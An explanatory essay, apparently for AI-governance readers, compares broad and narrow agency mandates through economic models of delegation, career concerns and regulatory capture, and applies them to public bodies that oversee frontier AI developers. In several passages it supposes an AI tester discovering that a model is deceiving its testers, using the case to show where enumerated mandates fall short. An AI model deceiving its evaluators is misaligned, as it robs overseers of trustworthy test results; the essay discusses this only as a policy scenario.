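# Broad and narrow agency mandates: accountability, mission creep and industry capture, and what they mean for overseers of frontier AI

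## What an agency's mandate decides

Legislatures leave much of the detailed work of carrying out laws to agencies, which are bodies of officials who write rules, inspect companies, grant licences or run tests. An agency's mandate, or charter, is the legal text that sets its subject, goals and powers. Some mandates are only a sentence or two long, and the officials have to work out what those sentences require. Others list the tasks or dangers the agency may deal with, and it has no authority over anything else. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades over how much to leave to agencies. The same question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments want public bodies to watch these companies and those bodies will need mandates.

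### Delegating to an agent who knows more

*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of economic theories of bureaucracy, notes that legislators don't have to delegate to an outside agency and could give the work to a bureaucracy inside the legislature. They mostly turn to agencies because they lack the time and technical knowledge to do the job themselves. Few members of Congress, for example, know how thick the wall of a reactor vessel should be. Delegation also helps legislators politically, because they can take credit for acting on a problem and let the agency take the blame for the burdens the action imposes.

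An agency's expertise makes it useful but also hard for the legislature to supervise. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the legislature as principal and the agency as agent. Gersen traces it to two conditions. First, officials may want something different from what legislators want, or disagree with them about how to get it. Second, officials know more than legislators about whether a problem needs regulation, which instrument would work, and how hard the agency is working. The problem is small when officials share the legislators' aims or legislators know as much as officials do.

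Some theorists assume that officials pursue budgets and power, as in the familiar picture of the empire-building bureaucrat. Others assume they pursue leisure, and still others autonomy. Gersen reports a general consensus that researchers do not know what a typical agency tries to maximise. Even selfless officials would like bigger budgets, since they could do more good with them.

The models that Gersen surveys express this as a trade-off. In a simple version, the result of a policy is x = p + ε, where p is the rule that officials apply and ε is a shock, with mean zero and variance σ², that legislators cannot foresee. Legislators want x = 0, and their loss is x². Officials want x = b, so b measures the disagreement, and they observe ε before they act. If legislators fix the rule in the statute, their best choice is p = 0, which gives x = ε and an expected loss of σ². If they delegate, officials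 choose p = b − ε, so the result is always b and the legislators' loss is b². Legislators therefore do better by delegating when b² is less than σ², that is, when the officials' different aims would cause a smaller loss than the legislators' own ignorance of the shock.

Legislators should leave officials more room as the subject becomes more uncertain, and less as their disagreement with those officials grows. The basic model assumes that officials gain their expertise without effort. When they have to work for it, as Gersen notes, legislators may under some conditions do better with officials who disagree with them, because those officials have more reason to make the effort.

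Legislators can limit an agency's discretion in advance, through detailed statutes, required procedures and restrictions on spending, or they can check its work afterwards. Gersen treats the two as substitutes. In US states where the legislature can veto what agencies do, for instance, statutes seem to be less detailed. Both methods suffer because legislators know less than the agency. Tight limits waste the expertise the legislature wanted from the agency, and legislators who could not design a policy themselves may also be unable to tell an honest mistake from slacking. Legislators also worry that officials will drift from the bargain they struck and that later legislators will undo it. Insulating the agency from later legislators also leaves it freer to drift.

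### Scope, precision and number of goals

People may call a mandate broad because of its scope (how many industries, activities or hazards it covers), its imprecise wording, or its number of goals. A vague mandate leaves the agency to decide what its goal requires, while an enumerated mandate lists the hazards or tasks the agency may deal with. Even an agency with a small subject and exact instructions can have two goals that conflict.

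Agencies combine these features in different ways. The US Federal Trade Commission has wide scope and a vague standard. In the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), Congress directs it to prevent "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries, with exceptions for banks, airlines and a few others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, covers one industry, but its standard, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, is also vague. If a legislature told an agency to test AI models only for biological and cyber dangers, that agency would have one industry and a list of hazards.

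In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2011), an appeals court observed that Congress never defined the nuclear standard of "adequate protection" in the statute. The judges quoted a 1968 ruling in which another court called the Atomic Energy Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency "free of close prescription". Courts can still enforce limits on a vague mandate. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the judges threw out the commission's rule on safety upgrades to existing plants. They held that the commission could weigh costs in some upgrade decisions, but that the rule also let it do so where Congress had ruled that out.

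Congress can also tighten a mandate's wording without changing its scope. In 1994 it barred the Federal Trade Commission from calling a practice unfair unless the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The commission still covered the same industries but had less freedom to decide what "unfair" meant.

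Lists leave room for judgment too. Legislators can add a catch-all clause that extends the list to similar hazards, and officials then have to decide what counts as similar. Even a closed list may settle only which hazards an agency covers. Our imaginary AI tester could not take up a third hazard, but unless legislators specified more, it would still choose which tests to run and which results should cause concern.

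The NRC's own past is the clearest example of a change in the number of goals. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to promote nuclear power as well as keep it safe. After years of complaints that the commission's safety programmes were too weak, Congress split it in 1974, giving regulation to the new NRC and promotion to a separate administration. The split removed the regulator's second goal but left the safety standard as vague as before. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan calls an agency a multiple-purpose regulator if it regulates and also has other important duties, such as promoting an industry or collecting revenue from it.

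Researchers who study agency performance use a wider term, goal ambiguity, for the room that an agency's stated goals leave for differing interpretations. It can come from vague wording or from having several goals, especially when they conflict. Carrigan also distinguishes between an agency's goals and its tasks. A central bank that also supervises banks may be tempted to go easy on struggling ones to hide its own mistakes in monetary policy, so its two goals conflict. But what its inspectors learn inside the banks helps it set monetary policy, so the tasks support each other. Splitting the agency would remove the conflict, but monetary policy would no longer benefit in this way from the inspectors' work.

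### Accountability, mission creep and capture

Critics of a mandate usually complain that the agency answers to nobody, that it has strayed from its mission, or that it serves the industry it oversees. An agency can have one of these problems without the others.

Accountability is the ability of legislators, courts and the public to judge an agency's work and impose consequences. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot force a change, but parliament can press the minister, who can press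 the agency.

By Bovens's definition, an agency is accountable only if it must answer to an identifiable forum and can face consequences if its answer is bad. Openness alone is not enough. An AI testing body that voluntarily published every result would still not be accountable if no one in particular had the right to question it. Consulting interested groups before a decision is not enough either, because accountability concerns what an agency has already done.

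Mission creep is the growth of an agency's work beyond the task the legislature created it for. The phrase is more common in political argument than in scholarship, and the people who use it generally disapprove of the growth. *"Mission Creep" Leads to Costly Duplication and Ineffectiveness*, from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, applies it to agencies that expand their roles without approval from Congress or the executive. *Mission Creep*, a glossary entry from the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, instead emphasizes how far regulatory activity grows beyond the original charter.

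Both elements matter, because legislatures often order agencies to take on new work. Government Executive (2011) reported a complaint by Nina Olson, then the US National Taxpayer Advocate, that Congress kept giving the Internal Revenue Service new work, including stimulus payments and parts of the health care reform, that was unlike its traditional job of collecting taxes. Olson thought the additions strained the agency's limited resources. They may have been unwise, but they were not mission creep, because Congress had ordered them. Overseers can identify mission creep by comparing an agency's present work with its original mandate and checking whether the legislature or the agency decided on each addition.

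The test is harder to apply when the mandate is vague, because the original boundary is a matter of opinion. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines a related idea, the spread of data systems into new uses, as an "imperceptibly transformative" change that is therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like more of the same, and people notice only afterwards that the system has become something else. Agencies also sometimes deny that they have a power. Gersen, who finds only mixed evidence of empire building, notes that the Environmental Protection Agency insisted it had no power over greenhouse gases in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007, and that the Food and Drug Administration denied for years that it could regulate tobacco.

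Capture occurs when regulation is steered toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) add that the shift must be consistent or repeated and that the industry must have intended it and acted to bring it about. Under their test, anyone who alleges capture should first offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

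Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard will miss some real cases, but they set it because so much of the usual evidence is weak. For example, scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, since the commission that regulated railroads would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence of what one interested observer predicted, not of what the commission did.

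Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. The remedy depends on which kind of capture has occurred, because a weakly captured agency is worth repairing.

Claims of capture tend to be weakest on the public interest, which everyone defines differently. Writing on the website ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one practical measure, the goals that the legislature wrote into statute. Capture is then harder to judge when the mandate is vague, because a regulator that gives an industry most of what it asks for may still be able to argue that the public has "adequate protection".

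### Mandates for the overseers of frontier AI

The case for overseeing frontier AI developers resembles the case for overseeing reactor operators. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and one that knows a lot of biology might help someone make a pathogen. The people harmed may not be the developer's customers, so the developer has too little commercial reason to protect them. A developer that spends longer on safety tests may also fall behind its rivals. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, already tests AI models, and members of Congress have proposed regulators with stronger powers.

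Delegation is harder for frontier AI than in the simple model, where the agency knows its subject. A new agency would know more about AI than legislators do but much less than the companies it oversaw, which have the models and training records and employ most of the specialists. Its mandate therefore has to help legislators supervise the agency and help the agency supervise the companies, even though the supervisor knows less in both cases.

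There are three main positions on how to write such a mandate. Supporters of narrow mandates hold that an agency with a few named tasks works better, because its staff know what to do and outsiders can tell whether they have done it. Supporters of broad mandates hold that legislators cannot list future dangers, so an agency needs room to interpret its task to keep up with the industry. A third group holds that breadth matters less than other choices, such as who can dismiss the agency's head, where its money comes from and how its managers run it. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) lends support to this third view, concluding from a review of the research that structure matters but does not fully determine how a regulator performs.

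## The case for a narrow, enumerated mandate

Supporters of narrow mandates start from the fact that governments can rarely pay officials by results. A company can tie its managers' pay to profit, but most agencies have no comparable figure. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Jean Tirole (1993) asks who could reliably measure the US State Department's success in promoting the country's "long-range security and well-being". The Environmental Protection Agency has to cut pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and even if it could measure both exactly, someone would still have to decide how much cost a given cut was worth. Agencies are also hard to judge by comparison, because there is often only one of each kind in a country, such as a tax service.

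Most officials earn much the same whether they do well or badly, so those who work hard do so for other reasons, such as belief in the job or hope of a better one. The case for a short list of tasks is that these motives work best when officials and the people watching them agree on what the job is.

### A sense of mission

The political scientist James Q. Wilson made the best-known version of the argument in *Bureaucracy* (1989), where he wrote that agencies should avoid vague objectives, settle on a set of critical tasks and develop a sense of mission. According to the summary of the book in Tirole's *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), a clear mission gives an agency its own culture and makes it easier to hire specialists. One of Wilson's examples is the US Social Security Administration, which had the goal "pay benefits on time and accurately". The clerk, the claimant, the manager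 and a member of Congress can all tell whether a payment was correct and on time. Few agencies do work this easy to check, and Wilson classified agencies by how much of their work and its results outsiders can observe.

Wilson also advised agencies to resist most new tasks that differ from their core tasks, especially those that compete with the core tasks. Many agencies do turn down new work. Tirole's 1993 paper suggests that officials avoid work when they don't know how good they would be at it, but acknowledges that fear of extra oversight or a clash of cultures may better explain the refusals.

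Wilson admitted that an agency with a strong mission gives work outside that mission "perfunctory attention, if any at all". Diplomats take little interest in embassy security, for example, and drug enforcement agents play down the problem of doctors who write improper prescriptions. Someone who favours narrow mandates would conclude that the neglected work belongs in another agency. An AI testing body might hire biologists and security experts to probe models for dangerous abilities. If Congress then told it to handle complaints about chatbot subscriptions as well, the staff would, on Wilson's account, treat the complaints as a distraction.

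An agency's mission can come from its leader rather than a statute. Gifford Pinchot, who headed the US forestry bureau from 1898, used training and tight management to persuade its staff that their job was to manage forests, not just to study them and teach people about their uses. Supporters of narrow mandates can still want a clear statute, because legislators can't count on finding such a leader and might not like the mission that leader chose.

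### Working for a reputation

Wilson argued from cases, while Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, use a mathematical model. In the model, first built by the economist Bengt Holmström, people work hard so that others will think they are capable. For an official, those others may be voters, future employers, or superiors who decide on promotions.

In the simplest version, an official's result on a task is y = θ + a + ε, where θ is the official's ability, a is effort, and ε is luck, with mean zero. Nobody, including the official, knows θ, and only the official sees a. Ability varies across officials with variance V, and luck has variance E. Observers see y and want to know θ, because ability will matter in the official's next job. They work out how much effort a person in that position would choose to make, subtract it from the result, and compare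 the remainder with the average official's ability. Because some of the difference is luck, they revise their estimate of θ by only V/(V + E) of the difference.

One more unit of effort therefore raises the result by one unit and the official's reputation by V/(V + E). Officials work harder until the burden of another unit of effort outweighs this gain, which they discount because it comes later. Observers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't mislead them about the official's ability. But an official who worked less than expected would get a worse result, which observers would attribute to low ability.

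With V = E = 1, the reward for a unit of effort is 1/2. If the official has n tasks that draw on the same ability, with separate luck in each, and observers weigh the results equally, each result moves their estimate by V/(nV + E). This is also the reward for a unit of effort on any of the tasks. It falls from 1/2 for one task to 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three, because observers rely less on each result when they have more of them.

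Suppose further that the official's disutility from effort is half the square of total effort, and ignore discounting. Total effort then equals the reward, so it halves when the number of tasks rises from one to three. If the official splits it evenly, each task gets 1/12 of a unit, a sixth of what the single task got. Three officials with one task each would supply 3/2 units in total, while three who each covered all three tasks would supply 3/4. In a 2023 paper, Tirole calls this effect "grasp all, lose all".

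Adding tasks does less harm when luck varies far more than ability. With V = 1 and E = 10, the reward falls only from 1/11 to 1/13 as the tasks go from one to three. The harm is small only because officials had little reason to work for their reputation in the first place. An agency that guards against rare disasters may be in this position, since a year without a disaster reveals little about its staff. A short list won't motivate them much unless the tasks on it have results that observers can see more often.

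The calculation also assumes that all the tasks draw on one ability. If each task tested a separate ability that employers valued for its own sake, observers would learn nothing about the others from a result on one, and extra tasks would not dilute the reward in this way. Similar tasks go together better when observers see only overall performance. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) describes the career-concerns approach as favouring focused jobs and grouping tasks that need similar skills, because overall performance is then a good guide to talent. So the model supports a mandate with either a single task or a few related ones.

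Officials also don't always work harder when observers know more about them. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of students whose talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and who can raise their grade by 1 if they work. If the school publishes grades and everyone expects students to be lazy, working helps only a student with talent 0, so the expected gain is 1/3. If the school reports only whether a student reached a pass mark of 1, the expected gain is 2/3. Students who need an expected gain between these figures to make working worthwhile will work if the school reports only passes, but not if it publishes grades. Under more regular assumptions about talent and luck, publishing grades leads to more effort, but the example still counts against the idea that an agency's overseers should always measure as finely as they can.

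### When outsiders cannot tell which task an agency is pursuing

Vague mandates weaken officials' motives in another way. Tirole's 1993 paper changes the model so that effort multiplies ability. The result is x = θe, where θ is ability and e is effort. Even an able official who makes no effort gets nothing done, so the result reveals nothing about ability. If observers assume that officials ignore a task, they ignore its results, and officials gain nothing by working on it. Officials do the work if observers assume they take the task seriously, because good results then earn them credit.

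Both outcomes are stable. If average ability is 1, the cost of effort is e²/2 and nobody discounts the future, then effort is either 0 or 1, and nothing about the task or the officials determines which. Tirole's example is the manager of a weapons programme whose superiors look only at whether the programme starts and survives. The manager has little reason to control costs, and because the superiors know this, they learn little about the manager from the costs.

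Legislators can help settle the matter by naming the task in the statute. Tirole borrows the idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist who found that people trying to coordinate without communicating often choose whatever stands out. A named task stands out, so officials expect the committee that oversees them to ask about it, and the committee expects officials to have worked on it. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for an enumerated mandate, because a few words of legal text can change behaviour without any bonus or penalty. A forceful leader can do the same, as Pinchot did.

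A mandate that lists two tasks may still leave one of them neglected. Suppose weak officials fail at both tasks whatever they do. A single success then proves ability, so able officials do best to put all their effort into one task. They will divide their effort only if observers require success at both tasks as proof of ability. Legislators who want both tasks done therefore have to make sure that someone asks about both.

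Outsiders may also not know which task an official chose. Tirole compares this to a student who could concentrate on either Latin or mathematics. A student who passes Latin and fails mathematics probably concentrated on Latin, but may have worked at mathematics and failed. Employers can't give full credit for the pass or full blame for the failure, so the student has less reason to work at either subject. Dewatripont and colleagues prove a version of this for a particular distribution of ability. In their companion paper on government agencies, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) find that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which mission the agency is pursuing. Agencies with several missions therefore get less autonomy.

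This matters for accountability in Bovens's sense. If an AI agency charged with making AI "safe and beneficial" did little testing for weapons risks, its head could tell a committee that the agency had spent the year on the benefits. The head of an agency charged with testing for two named dangers could not give that excuse.

In the model, officials work for whoever can advance their careers, which is awkward for supporters of narrow mandates. Tirole notes that the Federal Trade Commission's staff stress the legal side of a case when lawyers handle it and the economic side when economists do. The lawyers may be trying to impress law firms, and the economists their colleagues in universities and consulting. Such professional standards can give an agency a sense of mission, but not necessarily the mission its legislature intended. If an AI regulator's staff hoped to work for frontier developers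 later, they would most want to impress those companies, even under a narrow mandate.

### Limits that make favouritism easier to catch

Restricting a regulator may also make it less likely to side with an industry. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1989) ask why legislatures limit which industries regulators can deal with, make them hold hearings and forbid them certain tools. A regulator who always served the public would leave a harmful power unused, so taking powers away could only do damage. Laffont and Tirole attribute the restrictions to mistrust. Legislators can't foresee every situation, so they write an incomplete mandate and leave regulators to fill the gaps, and some regulators will fill them in an interest group's favour.

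Their model has a single monopoly, such as an electricity company, whose fixed costs are either high or low. The regulator knows which, but the public does not. The law may let the regulator subsidise the company, so that taxpayers help pay the fixed costs and the price does not depend on them. Or it may forbid subsidies, so that the price has to cover everything. Either way, the company gains if the regulator pretends that the fixed costs are high, and it can reward the regulator for this, for instance with the prospect of a job.

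Banning subsidies makes the regulator lie less often because it shifts the cost of favouritism from taxpayers to consumers, who then have a reason to look for it. When the law allows subsidies, the lie costs taxpayers money but leaves the price alone. Consumers have no reason to investigate and taxpayers are too scattered to do so, so the regulator always lies. Under a ban, the lie raises the price, so consumers sometimes pay for an investigation and can have the decision corrected in court if they find proof. The regulator then lies only some of the time, and less often when investigations are cheap.

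The ban also puts off customers who would have paid the cost of supplying their extra electricity, but won't pay a price that covers fixed costs too. Laffont and Tirole show that allowing subsidies is better for society when there is little uncertainty about the company's costs, and that the ban can be better when consumers can investigate at little expense. Public auditors could do some of this investigating, which would weaken the case for the ban.

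The model compares two sets of tools, not a short list of hazards with a long one, so it supports enumerated mandates only indirectly. It implies that a restriction guards against capture when some outsider has both the means and a reason to check the decisions left to the regulator. A body that had to report whether each AI model passed a fixed test might meet that condition, because rival developers and independent researchers could dispute the result. If the body could waive the test whenever an AI model's overall benefits justified it, these outsiders would find favouritism much harder to prove. Tirole's 1993 paper concludes more generally that rigid rules reduce what an interest group can gain by influencing an official. Like other tight limits, such rules also waste the expertise of honest officials.

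### Adding missions to existing agencies

Tirole returned to the subject in 2023, when politicians and campaigners wanted central banks to fight climate change. They also wanted competition authorities, which decide whether mergers and agreements between companies harm consumers, to consider jobs, inequality and the environment. Tirole shares these aims but thinks these agencies are mostly the wrong bodies to pursue them.

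Part of the objection is that somebody has to weigh the goals against each other. The Dutch competition authority once ruled against an agreement to close coal-fired power stations. It expected the closures to cost electricity consumers an extra €75 million a year. They would not have cut emissions, because the number of permits in the European trading system would have stayed the same. If they had cut emissions, the authority would have valued the benefit at €30 million. That figure depended on the price it put on carbon dioxide, and Tirole concludes that an agency making such comparisons needs someone to set that price for it. Companies may also exploit the wider goals by exaggerating the social benefits of a merger or a cartel.

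A second worry is that several agencies will share one task. Environment ministries already work on climate change, and central banks, competition authorities, courts and the International Monetary Fund increasingly see it as part of their mission. "All being accountable may mean that no-one is," Tirole writes. Companies have to guess how each body will judge them, and few of the bodies have the best tool, such as a carbon tax. A French law that requires environmental clauses in all public contracts raises similar problems. The implicit carbon price may differ greatly between local governments, many of which can't verify bidders' claims.

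This warning is compatible with the career-concerns model, which favours dividing tasks among more agencies, as long as each task belongs to one agency and each agency has few tasks. That is hard to arrange for AI, because a body that tested models for biological dangers would share the subject with health and security agencies. Its mandate would have to specify which agency was in charge.

New missions can also displace the old one. If legislators add duties without adding money, the agency has to take staff from its original work, much as Olson complained of the tax service. Tirole expects the largest shift when the new duties matter to politicians who influence the careers of the agency's leaders. Extra duties may also give governments an excuse not to act themselves. In 2021 the European Commission fined German carmakers for colluding over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. They had agreed,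 for example, on the size of the tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid, which left more room in the boot. Tirole cites research finding that this cartel harmed society but benefited car buyers. The fine was therefore the right outcome, but a competition authority, whose job is to protect consumers, imposed it because the officials responsible for pollution had not enforced their own rules.

A narrow mandate also helps protect an agency's independence. Tirole credits independent central banks with controlling inflation better than their politically controlled predecessors. In return for that freedom, they accept limited powers and a mission that others choose. An agency that moves into political questions gives politicians a reason to take back control. Tirole thinks the European Central Bank came close to giving them one in 2015, when it threatened to cut off support for Greece. If Greece had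 left the euro, the resulting misery could have ended the bank's independence.

Proposals for "green" central banks raise the same danger. Some campaigners want central banks to relax safety rules for banks that make climate-friendly loans, which Tirole fears could lead to another crisis like the one in subprime mortgages. Others want them to buy green companies' bonds. Tirole replies that green investors have had enough money but lack a business model, because governments will not price carbon properly. Toulouse School of Economics' plain-language version of the argument, *Who's in charge of saving the world?* (2023), adds that a green central bank would need a democratic mandate for the wider mission, oversight of its budget and enough staff to check emissions claims. A narrow mandate can still cover a new cause of a harm it lists. Tirole does not object to central banks testing whether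 climate change could make commercial banks fail, since they are already responsible for financial stability.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues against vague objectives on democratic grounds. Legislators make an agency independent so that it will keep to a goal, such as low inflation, that they might abandon for short-term reasons, such as an upcoming election. If the goal is vague, the agency has nothing definite to keep to, and unelected officials end up choosing the goal. Tucker would have legislators set an objective that the public can monitor and leave major value choices to elected politicians. US courts accept much vaguer delegations. His argument is strongest against agencies that ministers and presidents cannot direct. It is weaker against a unit inside a department, such as CAISI, because an elected government answers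 for what the unit does.

### Events the mandate did not foresee

The main objection to a narrow mandate is that something important will happen outside it. Tirole considers this objection valid. During the financial crisis, the eurozone crisis and the pandemic, central banks went well beyond their traditional role to support governments and markets, and Tirole thinks their policies moved in the right direction. In his view, a central bank is justified in trying new policies when a banking or government-debt crisis coincides with political deadlock.

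Tirole does not extend the concession to climate change and inequality, which "are unfortunately no longer unforeseen circumstances". Legislators have known about both for years and could have acted. If agencies step in whenever legislators fail to act, the limits on their mandates do little to constrain them. Even so, the 2023 paper calls it "respectable" to want central banks to act on climate as a last resort, given how long governments have delayed.

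Supporters of narrow mandates can also reply that politicians should deal with unforeseen dangers. In *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) favour giving tasks to politicians when flexibility is valuable and nobody is sure what society wants, and to unelected officials when politicians would think too much of the short term or vested interests have a lot at stake. Frontier AI fits both descriptions in part, because the dangers are changing and the companies have a great deal of money at stake. One option is for legislators to decide which dangers the mandate lists and for officials to apply it to particular companies.

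Legislators can prepare for some surprises. They can name a harm instead of its cause, so that an agency charged with preventing cyberattacks may examine any new way an AI model could help with one. They can also add a catch-all clause, though this makes the limits of the list somewhat vague. Tucker advises deciding beforehand what should happen when an emergency takes an agency to the limit of its powers, so that officials do not have to improvise during the crisis.

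Some dangers will still fall outside the mandate. Suppose our AI tester, which may look only for biological and cyber dangers, found that a model was deceiving its testers. The tester could investigate the deception on the ground that it might make the listed tests unreliable. If the deception had nothing to do with biology or computer security, the tester would have to report it to Congress and wait for a new law. The harm from the delay would depend on how fast Congress acted and how much damage the model could do in the meantime.

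## The case for a broad mandate

Supporters of broad mandates would say that our AI tester should not have had to wait for Congress. If its mandate had been to protect the public from serious harm by AI models, it could have acted on the deception at once. They also argue that agencies with a wide scope are harder for an industry to capture, and that narrow mandates leave gaps between agencies that companies learn to exploit.

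### Hearing from one industry or several

Many theories of capture describe an exchange of favours. In the conventional account, which Croley (2000) summarises in *Public Interest Regulation*, politicians need votes and campaign money, and organised groups supply them in return for favourable policies. Agencies make most of the detailed decisions, so legislators can deliver those policies only if they can influence agencies, which they can do by cutting a budget, holding a hearing or rewriting a statute. To use these powers, legislators need to know what the agency is doing, and interest groups readily tell them.

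When an agency oversees a single industry, most of the people who follow its work closely want the same thing. The companies supply its data, comment on its draft rules and complain to Congress when it is strict. The public may have more at stake in total, but few people have enough at stake individually to organise.

In *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992), the legal scholar Jonathan Macey drew on this imbalance to argue that legislators can influence an agency's later decisions by choosing at the start whether it will deal with one organised interest or several. An agency that deals with one industry hears mainly from that industry and comes to depend on its goodwill, while an agency that deals with several hears from rivals who have a reason to dispute each other's claims. Legislators who want to protect an industry can therefore give it an agency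 of its own.

In the US, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees markets in shares and other securities, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now. Some futures are bets on share prices, so stock exchanges and futures exchanges compete for customers. If the futures exchanges wanted to let traders put down smaller deposits, they would tell the CFTC how much this would help trade. A combined agency would also hear from the stock exchanges, which could pay experts to show that smaller deposits made defaults more likely. The stock exchanges would be protecting their own business, but officials would still get the evidence.

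James Madison made a similar argument in 1787 about the United States as a whole. Madison thought a large republic would contain so many factions that none could dominate and no coalition of them would last. VanHoose (2013), in *Evaluating the Centralized-Layers Approach to US Federal Financial Regulation*, contrasts this hope with the view of the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Stewart thinks central regulation has instead produced "Madison's Nightmare", a maze of "fragmented and often irresponsible micro-politics" inside the government. Supporters of broad mandates can answer that having a separate agency for each industry makes the fragmentation worse.

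Macey's argument works only if the industries' interests conflict on the rules the agency makes. Each industry also needs enough money and organisation to put its case, and the agency must not depend on one of them much more than the others. Finally, the industries have to prefer opposing each other to making a deal. If the stock and futures exchanges agreed to support each other's preferred exemptions, officials would hear from both industries, but neither would criticise the exemptions.

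This argument supports a mandate that is wide in scope, but not one that is vaguely worded. Some theorists of capture would have an agency oversee many industries under exact rules. VanHoose describes a model by the economist David Martimort in which a supervisor and the companies it oversees find it easier to collude the longer they deal with each other. Martimort concludes that the government must gradually replace the supervisor's discretion with fixed rules to prevent capture.

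### Gaps that companies can use

When legislators give each agency a list of hazards to oversee, some hazards will be on no agency's list. Companies can also change what they do so that it falls outside the list of an agency they find too strict, without breaking a rule or winning over an official.

Currency trading in the United States is an example from well before the 2008 financial crisis. Albrecht, Bronfman and Messenheimer (1996), in *Regulatory Regimes*, note that the law required futures trading to be open and competitive. Other traders could therefore see a large institution's order coming and move the price before the institution had finished buying. In the cash market, where institutions trade the currencies themselves, two parties could negotiate a deal in private. Large traders found this cheaper, and the cash market grew enormously while currency futures grew far less. A trader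 could take a similar position on the dollar in either market, but the CFTC's trading rules applied only to futures.

A supporter of broad mandates would want one agency to be responsible for all currency trading, so that it could decide whether private deals needed rules too. Albrecht and colleagues see traders' move to the cash market as a healthy response to excessive regulation. The growth of that market can't settle the disagreement, because it shows that traders moved but not whether anyone was harmed as a result.

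Banks could even choose their supervisor. Three federal agencies supervised US commercial banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A bank's supervisor depended on its charter, which was its legal licence to operate, and on whether it belonged to the Federal Reserve System. A bank that disliked its supervisor could switch by changing its charter or its membership. VanHoose describes the three agencies as competing for clients. Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which each supervisor relaxes its standards to keep its banks.

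The evidence on banks that switch supervisors is more reassuring than that fear suggests. VanHoose reports a study by Richard Rosen of more than 1,500 banks that switched between 1983 and 1999. Rosen concluded that the pattern fitted a benign kind of competition, which leads supervisors towards similar and suitable rules. The economist Edward Kane, whom Albrecht and colleagues quote, also thought that an agency would improve if short-sighted rules made it lose companies and the part of its budget they provided. But Rosen's data end in 1999, so they do not cover the years just before the crisis.

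After the crisis, many people believed that poor cooperation among federal agencies had contributed to it. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee mainly of the agencies' heads, to coordinate their work. VanHoose thinks the change reduced duplication and made a race to the bottom less likely. But it also gave up some possible gains from specialisation and competition, and combining more functions increased the danger of capture. VanHoose calls the net effect on the quality of regulation ambiguous.

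### Why legislators choose vague words

Legislators often have good reasons to write vague statutes. They lack the time and expertise to settle every detail, and they can't be sure what a detailed rule would do. Gersen gives the example of seat belts and other car restraints, which protect people in a crash but may lead drivers who feel safer to drive more aggressively. An agency can track the number of deaths and change the rule in response.

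Vague wording can also hold a coalition together. A legislature might be split evenly among members who want strict limits on AI models, members who want light testing and members who want no law. If the first two groups would each rather have no law than the other's version, no detailed bill can pass. Both might still vote for a duty to ensure "adequate protection", each hoping the agency will eventually interpret the phrase its way.

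The two groups can then continue the argument through appointments, budgets and hearings. *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform* (Rodriguez, 1994) describes a new regulatory programme as the start of a process that brings politicians both opportunities and risks. The industry can also take part, and it has some advantages. An article in the magazine *Regulation* suggests that officials may adopt cautious policies because they need companies' information and cooperation. Officials also have smaller budgets than the industries they regulate, and a few long court cases could use up the money.

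A statutory list of hazards is hard to amend. To add one, supporters have to find time on a crowded agenda and assemble a majority again, while an industry that benefits from the omission needs to block them at only one stage. Reopening the statute also puts existing entries at risk, because opponents may demand that one be removed in exchange. Gersen suggests that legislators may therefore prefer even a self-interested agency's reading of its own powers to spelling out those powers in advance or letting a court decide them afresh.

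Some scholars also see benefits in vague goals once an agency is operating. *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews the good and bad effects of ambiguity that many authors have observed. The benefits usually claimed are that it gives managers flexibility when conditions change and allows groups with different aims to support the same agency. For example, farmers and hikers might both defend the budget of an agency that looks after "the health of the countryside".

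The two benefits may not coexist for long. Once the agency uses its flexibility to close a footpath or restrict a pesticide, one of the groups will find that it meant something different by "a healthy countryside". Rainey and Jung treat such claims as propositions to test, and describe research that measures how ambiguous an agency's goals are.

Flexibility matters most when a danger appears that nobody had thought to list, like the deceptive model our AI tester found. Supporters of broad mandates expect such surprises to be common with AI because developers cannot fully predict what a new model can do.

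### Whether the added industries disagree

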